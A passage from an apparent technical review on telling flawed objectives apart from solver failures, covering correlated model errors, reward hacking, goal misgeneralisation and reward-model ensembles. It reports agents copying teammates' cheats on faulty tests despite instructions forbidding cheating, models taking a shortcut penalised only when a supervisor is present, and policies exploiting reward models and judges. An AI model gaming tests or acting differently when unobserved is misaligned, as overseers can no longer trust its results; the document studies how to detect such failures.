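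When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also matched more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these similarities. In their regression for the smaller leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies match on about 60 percent of the questions that both get wrong, compared with about 74 percent for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, matched on 99.87 percent of such questions, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

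This weakens the argument that solvers would be unlikely to all choose the same "wrong" answer unless the answer key was faulty. Suppose two solvers always match when the key is faulty. If they chose at random among three wrong options when the key was correct, a match would triple the odds that the key is faulty. At the match rate Kim and colleagues observed, it would multiply those odds by only about 1.7.

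### The effective number of solvers

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a model had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. Individual models were wrong on 28 to 36 percent of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one of the 1,000 pairs, but they were all wrong on 51.

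Kohli summarised the overlap as an effective number of solvers,

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*),

where *k* is the number of models and *r* the average correlation between the errors of two models. Here *k* is 9 and *r* is 0.391, so the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.128, and *n* is 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. The share of the nine models that get an item wrong therefore varies from item to item about as much as it would for two independent models. With the same average correlation, no number of additional models could raise *n* above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

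Items that people found difficult explain little of this. Kohli sorted the items by how much the annotators disagreed and calculated how accurate a majority vote of independent models would have been at each level. The real panel was 22 percentage points less accurate than that, and only 6.8 percent of the shortfall came from shared difficulty. Dividing the items more finely, into ten levels, raised the figure to 13.5 percent. The models' shared bias towards answering "contradiction" is a more specific clue. It accounted for about half of the wrong answers on items that all nine got wrong. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ can be high for language models on items that people find easy.

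The effective number is useful for comparing groups of solvers, but putting it straight into Bayes' rule can give the wrong probability. In the mixed example, the correlation between two solvers on sound tasks is 0.21, so five solvers count as 2.7. Treating them as 2.7 independent solvers that each fail 30 percent of the time gives a 58 percent probability of a flaw, but the correct figure is 43 percent. The formula uses only the average correlation between pairs, but the chance that all the solvers fail depends much more on the hardest tasks.

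Counting unanimous failures directly is better. In Kohli's data, *q* is 51 in 1,000. If that rate held on sound tasks in a benchmark where 5 percent of tasks are flawed, a unanimous failure by these nine models would raise the probability of a flaw only to about 51 percent. If the models' errors were independent, the same failure would make a flaw almost certain. The 51 percent figure could be somewhat low, because the annotators often disagreed and some of the 51 items may have debatable answers.

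Mixing model families lowers the correlation, but may do little for joint failures. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open-weight models from five families as they judged whether claims were true. For most of the analysis they used probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then both accept the same false claim at the rate

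*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose that each of two models wrongly accepts 20 percent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4 percent of the time. With one type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. Those correlations would raise this joint error to 9.8 percent within families and 8.2 percent across them. The gap in their data was even smaller, with joint errors of 9.8 and 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower across families, but the joint error was higher, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent within families. The joint error of individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so an investigator learns more by measuring it for the solvers they are using than by checking that the solvers come from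 different families.

Repeated samples from one model are weaker evidence still. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a study in which 53 participants in a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI models on difficult science questions. On 77 percent of the entries, gpt-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of the samples, and in 48 percent of those cases the answer was wrong. An investigator who counted the samples as 50 solvers would see near-unanimous failure on many entries. The samples should count as one solver, and they give a more precise estimate of its failure rate.

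### When solvers can see each other's work

The calculations so far assume that solvers work separately. Many AI agents now share files, logs and messages. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on the effects of this sharing, with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems that included a faulty test that only cheating code could pass, and the instructions forbade cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

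When agents running gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put them in teams that shared a record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, labelled as accepted or rejected. 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The faulty test was present throughout, so the rise came from seeing teammates' accepted cheats.

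At the 7 percent rate, five isolated agents would all cheat in fewer than two of every million trials. If one agent cheats at that rate and the other four then see its accepted code and copy it at the 94 percent rate, all five cheat in about 5.5 percent of trials, so the other four add very little evidence beyond the first.

Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, but not whether that code had passed. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating. Three rounds after the first effects appeared, 12 percent of agents were cheating in networks with warnings and 30 percent in those without.

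Marking a bad solution as rejected does not restore independence. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Starting with a new agent worked better. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 percent cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, even though its record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39 percent cheated, not much above the 32 percent among agents whose first problem had also had an empty record.

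Isolated agents can still share instructions. In one experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Only 4 of 68 cheated without that sentence, though these agents also differed in belonging to teams with an empty record. An investigator should therefore vary what the instructions say about grading, even though Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the prompt's style had little effect.

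How far a failure spreads also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so other kinds of failure may spread faster or more slowly.

### What to measure and report

The investigator mainly needs to measure *q*, the rate at which the same solvers all fail on similar tasks with a sound objective. To do this, the investigator can check a random sample of tasks by hand, run every solver on the sound ones, and calculate the share that all of them fail. Estimating *q* from unchecked tasks would count flawed ones as sound. Gorbett and colleagues note that two accurate models will both appear wrong on a mislabelled item, so including such items would make the estimate of *q* too high, and real flaws would look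 like ordinary shared errors.

Small samples cannot show that *q* is close to zero. If none of 100 sound tasks defeats every solver, *q* could still be about 3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. With 5 percent of tasks flawed, a unanimous failure would then justify only about a 64 percent probability that the task is flawed. Justifying the 96 percent in the first example would take more than 1,200 sound tasks without a unanimous failure. The problem is worse for flight software, which has to be far more reliable. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at that level of reliability.

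Comparing solvers in pairs needs less data. If one solver fails *F*₁ of *T* tests and another fails *F*₂, the expected number of shared failures is *F*₁*F*₂/*T* if the failures are independent. For two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests, that is 1.2. By Nogueira and colleagues' formula, the standard deviation is about 0.9, so five shared failures would be more than four standard deviations above the expected number. Tests that are hard for every solver also produce extra shared failures, so Nogueira and colleagues analysed ordinary and edge cases separately.

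Gorbett and colleagues check for shared errors without an answer key by asking each model about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and, separately, whether it is greater. If two models accept both statements, they share at least one error. On three of the datasets, this check caught between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in the models' direct answers, after they corrected for a tendency to say yes. It misses cases where both models consistently choose the wrong statement.

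A report of a shared failure should state how many solvers the investigator tried, including any left out, and why those were left out. Ron and colleagues, for instance, excluded 21 of their 69 combinations before the main test. The report should also state how many tasks the investigator searched, because a task that all five solvers fail is more surprising if it was chosen in advance than if it is one of 117 found among 1,000. For each solver, the report should give the failure rate on sound tasks, the model family and the instructions. It should also include each solver's answer, because solvers that gave different answers cannot all have been right.

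The probability of a flaw should be stated with the assumptions behind it, ideally as a range. With the numbers in the table above, a failure shared by three agents, as in Trashchenkov's benchmark, gives a 66 percent probability of a flaw if the tasks are equally hard and 37 percent if they are not. This fits his advice to treat such a pattern as grounds for suspicion.

The report should state how much of the others' work each solver could see. If the solvers had any contact, the investigator should rerun them in fresh sessions with empty records and count only the failures that recur.

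## Testing whether the objective or the solver is at fault

Agreement among solvers gives only a probability that the objective is flawed. Comparing scores is a more direct test.

### The price of avoidance

The *price of avoidance* is the best score attainable under the objective minus the best score attainable without the failure. In the notation of the Rashomon set,

price = (max *J* over all solvers in Π) − (max *J* over the solvers in Π that avoid the failure).

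The best score among all solvers in Π is at least as high as the best score among those that avoid the failure, because those solvers also belong to Π. If the first score is clearly higher, every solver that earns it fails and better training makes the failure more likely, so the objective is misspecified. If the two scores are equal, some solver can earn the best score without failing, and the investigator has to look for another cause.

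The result depends on how the investigator describes the failure. If the failure in CoastRunners were described as "circling in this lagoon", a boat that circled somewhere else would count as avoiding it, and the reward lost by avoiding it could be near zero. "Not finishing the race" is a better description.

Finding that the intended behaviour gives up no reward also doesn't show whether it ties with the alternative or clearly beats it. In the miniature boat race, the two tie at every step. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a version where the boat starts beside an arrow, and both laps and looping alternate between gaining 2 points and losing 1.

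### One behaviour with two causes

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a case small enough to work out by hand. An agent starts in the top left corner of a five-by-five grid and should reach a goal in the bottom right. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 points for every earlier step. Two other cells hold pits, which also end the episode. The agent normally loses 10 points for entering a pit, but students using the tool can change that number.

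The agent learns by Q-learning. It keeps a table of estimates of how valuable each move is in each cell and updates the table after every step. To discount future rewards, it multiplies each one by 0.95 for every step of delay.

The shortest route to the goal takes eight steps. Seven of them cost 0.1 and the eighth earns 10, so the route is worth

−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) + 0.95⁷ × 10 = −0.603 + 6.983 = 6.38.

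The nearest pit is four steps away. If falling into it earns *R* points, that route is worth

−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) + 0.95³ × *R* = 0.8574*R* − 0.285.

The pit is worth about 4.0 with a pit reward of +5 and 16.86 with a reward of +20. The two routes are worth the same when the pit reward *R* satisfies 0.8574*R* − 0.285 = 6.38, which gives *R* = 7.774. The best policy goes to the goal below that reward and to the pit above it.

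Jueng trained agents from ten random seeds with each of the two rewards, and all of them ended in a pit. At +20, avoiding the pit lowers the best achievable return by 16.86 − 6.38 = 10.48, so the reward is misspecified and the agents optimised it correctly. At +5, avoiding the pit does not lower the best achievable return, and reaching the goal scores 2.38 points more than ending in the pit, so the agents did badly even by the reward as written.

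The agents went into the pit because it is closer than the goal and ends the episode. At +5, every training episode ended in a pit, so the agents could not learn what the goal was worth. Jueng calls this an exploration failure, a kind of capability failure in which the solver could carry out the better behaviour but never finds it. He admits he first mistook it for reward hacking. All ten seeds would have seemed to support that reading, but they used the same algorithm and explored in the same way.

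Changing the discount can change which strategy the objective favors. Without discounting, the goal is worth 9.3 and the pit *R* − 0.3, so the pit becomes the better choice when *R* exceeds 9.6 instead of 7.774. With a pit reward of 9, an agent trained with the 0.95 discount should prefer the pit, even though the goal has the higher undiscounted score. This mismatch can easily arise in practice. Leike and colleagues, for example, trained their agents with discounting but scored their gridworlds without it. An investigator should therefore calculate each strategy's value with the discount used in training. In the boat race, the discount makes no difference because the two strategies earn the same points at the same times.

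### When nobody can compute the best score

On a grid with 25 cells, a computer can work out the value of the best policy exactly. For a video game or a language model, the investigator usually has only the best scores found so far for policies with and without the failure, and either score could be below the true maximum.

If a solution without the failure scores higher than those of all the failing solvers, the solvers missed a better solution, and the known failure is not what the objective rewards most. If it scores lower, avoiding the failure may lower the best achievable score, or the solution may just be poor. The investigator then has to improve the solution and compare again.

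**Scoring a reference solution.** The simplest reference is a hand-written policy or a recording of a human player. At a pit reward of +5, a scripted walk to the goal earns 6.38, more than the agents' 4.0, so scoring one would have shown without any training that the solver was at fault. In CoastRunners, even a perfect race would score lower than circling, which points to the objective.

The best score that solvers have already reached is a poor substitute for a reference score. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents on levels where the agent fell furthest below the best attainable score. They estimated the best attainable score either by solving the level exactly or by taking the highest score the agent had reached on it. In a game where the agent collects keys to open chests, agents rarely earned high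 scores by chance on the levels that mattered, so the second estimate was too low, and one version of the method that used it did worse than ordinary training.

The reference also has to match the particular failure. *HARVE* (2026) reports a test in which eight open reward models each scored a good response and a response built to exploit the model. On average, the models scored the good response higher in 67.5 to 84.1 percent of pairs. But one model did so in only 21 percent of pairs for an attack called hedge stripping. An investigator who looked only at the averages would conclude that the objective usually favours good answers and miss the failure it rewards. The test counts ties against the good response, so some of these cases could be underspecification.

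For a suspected wrongful rejection, the reference should be a solution that someone has checked without relying on the grader. If the grader fails that solution, the grader is wrong. For answer keys, item-response statistics, which compare how strong and weak solvers do on each question, can suggest which questions to check first.

A reference solution shows what the objective rewards, but the person or script that produced it may be able to do things the solvers cannot. To test whether the solvers can produce the intended behaviour, the investigator asks them for it directly, through a prompt or some extra training, and scores the result under the original objective. Shah and colleagues use a similar idea in their provisional definition of capability: a model is capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with learning the task from scratch.

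Çağatan and Zhao ran such a test on their text version of the boat race. Their ordinary prompt showed the grid and the available moves but did not explain the goal or the rewards. With this prompt, Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged −19.94 on the visible reward and −9.06 on the hidden score for progress. When they told the model to complete laps, the visible reward rose to 6.82 and the hidden score to 21.96. Since both rose together, the visible reward was not what had kept the model from making progress.

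The model's score does not fit their description of its original behaviour as an exploit. In 50 steps, a boat that loops on one arrow can earn 25 points by entering arrow cells correctly 25 times, the same number of correct entries as in steady laps. The model scored −19.94, which corresponds to about ten correct entries, so it probably did not know what to do. Even after being told the goal, it earned only about a quarter of the maximum. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned almost all of the maximum without that help, which suggests that lack of ability was most of the problem.

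Direct training can fail because of its settings. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* reports that boats trained on the hidden progress score never learned to drive a lap when future rewards were discounted too heavily. An investigator should try several training settings before concluding that a solver cannot do the task.

More training or more varied exploration can show whether solvers settled for the first strategy that worked. Çağatan and Zhao tried several ways to widen the search in a gridworld called Absent Supervisor, where a shortcut crosses a tile that is penalized only when a supervisor is present. The agent should always take the longer route, but the models learned to take the shortcut. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed this but did not prevent it. Showing the models more of their own history did not help. A small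 training bonus for randomness changed nothing, and a bonus ten times larger made their output incoherent.

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models failed to explore in Absent Supervisor, as they did in the boat race, but the rewards suggest a different explanation. Each step in Absent Supervisor subtracts a point, so when the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns more than the longer route. A model that discovered the longer route would lose points by keeping to it. In the boat race, a model that tried laps would lose no points. Better exploration might therefore fix the boat race, but it cannot fix Absent Supervisor while the reward stays the same.

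Their Island Navigation task resembles the pit worth +5. The smaller models walked into water, which ended the episode and so stopped the loss of one point per step. Reaching the goal would have earned far more. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model reached it and scored about 45, close to the maximum. That run is enough to show that the reward permits the intended behaviour, even though the model's other runs did worse.

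An investigator can also take a solver that already behaves as intended and continue training it on the original objective. If it starts to fail in the same way as the others while its score rises, the objective scores the failure higher than the intended behaviour. If it keeps behaving as intended and outscores the failing solvers, they probably never found that behaviour. This test avoids waiting for a random search to reach the intended outcome.

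### How the failure changes with capability

When there is no good reference solution, the investigator can compare weaker and stronger solvers. The best-known early study to make this comparison is Pan and colleagues (2022), which tested nine flawed rewards across four environments: traffic control, Covid restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. In each environment, the largest network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly.

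In one of the traffic tasks, a network controlled cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The intended outcome was a short commute, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge while slowing the other traffic only slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also lengthened the average commute because the stopped cars were stuck. The reward had always favoured this strategy, but you could not have seen that from how the smaller networks behaved.

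In the insulin task, whether the larger networks failed depends on whose preferences count. The reward measured medical risk, and larger networks lowered that risk by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues based the true reward on the patient's expected costs, which rose. A doctor might reasonably have preferred the larger networks' treatment.

The other four flawed rewards caused no such drop, so a flat or improving trend does not show that an objective is sound. The result can also depend on how the investigator measures capability. Under one Riverraid reward, which gave too little weight to smooth flying, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training eventually did, after an initial rise. Another Riverraid reward favored surviving while shooting little. Larger networks mostly did better on the true reward as well, but some agents exploited a bug that held the plane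 still at the start of the level.

Newer studies of language models often find the opposite trend. *SpecBench* (2026) tests coding agents on long projects and compares their scores on visible and held-out tests. Weak and strong models both came close to full marks on the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the held-out tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, though even the strongest model still had one.

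The two results are compatible. In the traffic task, the exploit scored higher than the intended behaviour, so more capable networks moved towards it. In the coding projects, both sound and brittle programs could pass the visible tests. Stronger models wrote sound programs more often, though the tests barely required it. A failure that becomes less common as models get more capable can therefore still come from an underspecified objective, and it may return when the tasks get harder.

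*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives some support for this. In its experiments with five models playing text games, hacking became more common as the games got harder, for most models and games. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. A fixed set of tasks becomes easier as models improve, so the hacking rate can fall even though the objective is just as flawed. The investigator should therefore compare strong and weak solvers on tasks that are about equally hard for each.

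Another way to separate the two influences is to hold capability fixed and vary the reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this with models of 2 to 32 billion parameters that answered safety questions about images. Hacking decreased with size. But at 32 billion parameters the "worse rate", one of the paper's measures of failure, was still 54.9 percent under the flawed reward and 26.4 percent under an improved one. A difference this large between models of the same size suggests that the reward is at fault.

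The text gridworlds show trends in both directions. In one gridworld, the agent should water tomatoes but can instead step on a tile that makes them all look watered. Çağatan and Zhao tested four models on it without further training. The models' ranking by visible reward was the exact reverse of their ranking by hidden reward, although three of the hidden scores were close. GPT-5-mini had the highest visible reward, 13.26, and the lowest hidden reward, 3.41.

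In Absent Supervisor, by contrast, both scores rose with model size. In two of the three runs with 7 billion parameters, the visible reward reached about 25 and the hidden one about 10. With 14 billion parameters they reached about 40 and 25, before training had fully converged. An investigator who tracked only the hidden score would see improvement and miss that the gap between the two scores stayed at about 15 points. Leike and colleagues designed the hidden scores to reflect progress on the task as well as safety, so a model can raise its hidden score just by getting better at the task. The investigator should track how often the failure itself occurs.

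Weak solvers can also look safe because they misunderstand the situation. In a gridworld about shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a hidden score of 41.27, far above either GPT model, because it did not avoid a tile that could switch it off. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect, and that after being switched off it concluded it had picked the object up. A model that understood the tile might have gone around it. If stronger models start to do so, safety will appear to decline, although the earlier model never chose to be safe. Before treating a solver as an exception to a shared failure, the investigator should check why it succeeded, for example by changing what the tile looks like.

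### Goal misgeneralisation as a false alarm

The most misleading case is a correct reward that produces competent agents with the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left, dodges obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only way to earn points. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. The behaviour was consistent across random seeds.

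On the new levels, collecting the coin earns 10 points and running past it earns nothing, so the failing runs score badly under the reward that trained the agents. This suggests that the agents learned the wrong goal from a sound reward, although an observer might well blame the reward because the agents were skilled, had scored well in training and all failed in the same way. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two problems by whether the failing behaviour scores highly under the training reward, which indicates a misspecified reward, or poorly, which indicates a misgeneralised goal. The investigator can check by scoring the failing runs under the training reward in the situations where the failure occurs.

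Counting collected coins understates the problem, because an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it sometimes. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) tested a trained agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A simple program that moved or jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50 percent. They think the agent's small lead may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

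Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten seeds and made the coin invisible. The agents scored almost the same as when they could see it, so they had been collecting coins mostly by accident. Langosco and colleagues found a slightly weaker effect. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that ignored it completely. They also built levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, which suggests it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

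The agents could learn the intended behaviour quickly. Armstrong and colleagues developed an agent that formed two guesses about what the reward was for, and a person chose the correct one. After 100,000 further steps of training on that guess, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. The standard agent had trained for 200 million steps. The results come from the company that sells the method, which is proprietary, but they suggest that a lack of skill was not the main obstacle.

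Two groups of researchers reduced the failure by varying the coin's position during training, without changing the reward. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels, the agents went for it much more often, and more variation helped further. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the last 20 percent of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere.

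A wrong goal can survive training when few training levels separate it from the right one. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that a share α of the training levels separate the two goals. A policy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most α on average, because it does as well as possible on all the other levels. If α is no larger than ε, the tolerance within which training finds the best policy, then the policy counts as good enough, which means it belongs to the Rashomon set. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a version of this result. It shows only that such a policy can exist, and whether training finds it depends on what the network learns most easily.

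In the original CoinRun levels, α is zero, so the reward and the training levels together don't favour either goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested larger values in three maze games with ordinary training. In two of the games, agents pursued the wrong goal until about 10 percent of the levels separated the goals. In the third, 1 percent was enough to prevent this, and training much longer on the same mix of levels helped only slightly. A score advantage for the intended behaviour may therefore be real but too small to change what the agent learns.

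Sometimes nobody has decided what the right goal is. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 cases. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, which the training reward did not determine.

### From test results to causes

Before using the table, the investigator should score the best available reference solution in the situations where the solvers fail. A failure can have more than one cause.

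| Score of the reference solution | Further result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly below the failing solvers | Improving the reference does not close the gap | Misspecified objective, high-scoring failure |
| A failing grade | Independent checks confirm that the solution is correct | Misspecified objective, wrongful rejection |
| Level with the failing solvers | Training still produces the failure | Underspecified objective |
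| Clearly above the failing solvers | Solvers succeed after a prompt, brief tuning or a wider search | Capability failure: the solvers never found the behaviour |
| Clearly above the failing solvers | Solvers fail even when researchers train them directly for the task in several ways | Capability failure: the solvers cannot carry it out |
| Clearly above here, but about level in the training situations | Solvers act competently, and more varied training situations remove the failure | Goal misgeneralisation |
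| Level or above | Solvers with separate data, ancestry and communication avoid the failure | Common cause |
| Any | Closer inspection shows that the solvers' result meets the intention | Mistaken judgement |
| No reference available | The investigator has only the trend with capability | Undecided |

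## Applying the method to learned reward models

When no program can score an answer, such as a summary or a piece of advice, developers often train a network to predict which answer people would prefer. This reward model is the objective for the language model trained against it. It is also a solver with its own objective, which is to reproduce the human judgements it learned from. An investigator can therefore train several reward models on the same judgements and look for errors they share.

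The judgements usually come in pairs. A rater reads two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives each response a score *r*, and the standard Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50 percent. A response that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and one that leads by two points has an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

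Developers then use the scores in two main ways. *Best-of-n selection* draws *n* responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. Both methods favor high scores, so they also favor responses the reward model overrates.

### Combining several reward models

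An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, in the hope that they overrate different responses. The simplest way to combine the scores is to take the mean. More cautious rules take the lowest score, or subtract the standard deviation from the mean so that disagreement counts against a response. Here is how the three rules treat some invented scores from five members:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus deviation |
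|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad answer that one member overrates | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Bad answer that all members overrate | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the good one, and the cautious rules correct this. No rule corrects the third row, because the members' scores contain no sign of a problem.

Taking the minimum also has a technical weakness. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so one member of the ensemble could score every response to a prompt ten points lower and fit the data equally well. That member would then always set the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

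### Twenty-five reward models per task

Their study is the most direct test of how far reward models trained on the same data agree. They pretrained the language model T5 with five random seeds, then fine-tuned each version with five more seeds. This gave 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising articles without factual errors.

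On held-out data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the middle size they averaged 69.3 percent on the Reddit task, and the standard deviation was at most 1.2 percentage points for any task and size. They are therefore close to a Rashomon set.

The reward models agreed much less about the responses that optimisation selects. On the Reddit and assistant tasks, two models from different pretraining seeds picked different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed with the selecting model scored its winners higher than the other models did. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement, especially when the penalty for drifting from the initial policy was weak. This is another case of underspecification, because the preference data did not determine how to score these new responses.

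Ensembles of five reward models helped, and varying the pretraining seed helped most. When the largest reward models selected summaries of Reddit posts, a typical single model's choices beat the original language model's output 85.3 percent of the time. This rose to 87.3 percent for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and to 90 percent for one whose members differed in pretraining seed. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores, and more cautious ways of combining scores made little difference overall.

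The judge for those percentages was an even larger reward model trained on the same preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences, as a judge and found more reward hacking after reinforcement learning. A judge that shares training data with the ensemble can share its errors, so it is a poor check on them.

### Failures that the ensembles rewarded

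Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the optimised responses with the preference data by hand. They found five changes that the ensemble had not prevented, because its members also gave the altered responses high scores.

On the assistant task, about 8 percent of the responses in the preference data were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning, the share was about 50 percent with the ensemble, and about the same with three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original post. With every member of the ensemble, summaries in the task that rewarded factual accuracy became shorter and lost most of their specifics, including numbers.

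Ensembles also helped little on the factual task. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models could reach a high reward in the same simple way, by producing outputs with very little content.

### A more favourable result

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five small reward models and selected from as many as 12,500 responses per prompt. True quality did not decline when they scored each response by the lowest of the five rewards, or by the mean reward minus a multiple of the variance. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final result by about 30 percent, and by about 75 percent when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, both rules needed only a small drift penalty to prevent a decline, while a single model needed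 a penalty 20 times larger, which hurt performance.

Greater variety among the five models cannot explain the better result, because they differed only in their fine-tuning seed, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the weaker source of variety. The search was also no less intense, at least in best-of-*n* selection, where Eisenstein and colleagues drew at most 64 responses.

The more likely explanation is that the studies defined quality differently. In their main experiments, Coste and colleagues used a larger "gold" reward model instead of human raters, both to label the training pairs and to judge the final responses. If the gold model overrated lists, the smaller models would learn to do so from its labels, and a rise in lists would count as an improvement. The design therefore cannot detect a flaw in the preferences themselves. Their wrong labels were also random, so the resulting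 errors differed between the five ensemble members, and an ensemble is good at removing such errors. Consistent with this, the plain mean did lead to a decline when labels were wrong, while the rules that penalise disagreement did not.

Even a separate gold judge may share the error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, describes policies trained with reasoning models as judges. Their outputs also exploited the gold judge and won 89.6 percent of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

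### What disagreement can and cannot reveal

The two studies suggest that if the members disagree about a bad response, only some of them are wrong, but if they all score it highly, the error comes from something they share.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into mathematics. Suppose each of *J* members makes an error with two independent parts, a shared part with variance *C* and an individual part with variance *U*. Then

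variance of the ensemble's mean error = *C* + *U*/*J*,

expected disagreement = *U* × (*J* − 1)/*J*,

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. With five members and *U* = 1, disagreement is 0.8 whatever the value of *C*. But the variance of the ensemble's error is 0.2 if there is no shared part and 1.2 if *C* = 1. Two ensembles can therefore disagree equally often although one has six times the error variance of the other.

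They also proved that no one can detect a shared error from the members' scores alone. Suppose every reward model gives a response three extra points when it contains a list. The scores would be the same whether lists really make answers three points better or all the models overrate them by three points. Only evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a human judgement or a verified answer, can distinguish the two cases.

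The outside evidence has to be reliable. If the investigator measures the members against a single judge that is stronger but unreliable, the judge's mistakes look exactly like an error that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to use two outside judges whose errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. Comparing the members with both judges then isolates the members' own error.

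The other half of the rule also needs qualifying, since disagreement does not always mean that some member is wrong. The question may have no right answer. When a prompt asks for the greatest thing ever in one word, reward models built on Google's Gemma tend to score "Love" highest and one built on Meta's Llama scores "Freedom" highest, because the preference data did not settle which answer is better.

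### Finding what the members share

When the reward models in an ensemble all score a bad response highly, the shared error may come from the preference data, the instructions given to raters, the pretraining, or a common way of extrapolating to responses unlike any in the data. Three of the five failures that Eisenstein and colleagues found show how to begin telling these causes apart.

In the Reddit data, the summaries that raters preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected. A reward model that favours length therefore predicts raters' choices slightly better, so at least part of the length bias comes from the data. But the optimised summaries were far longer than either group. The data contain little evidence about summaries that long, and all the reward models in the ensemble extrapolated the trend in the same direction.

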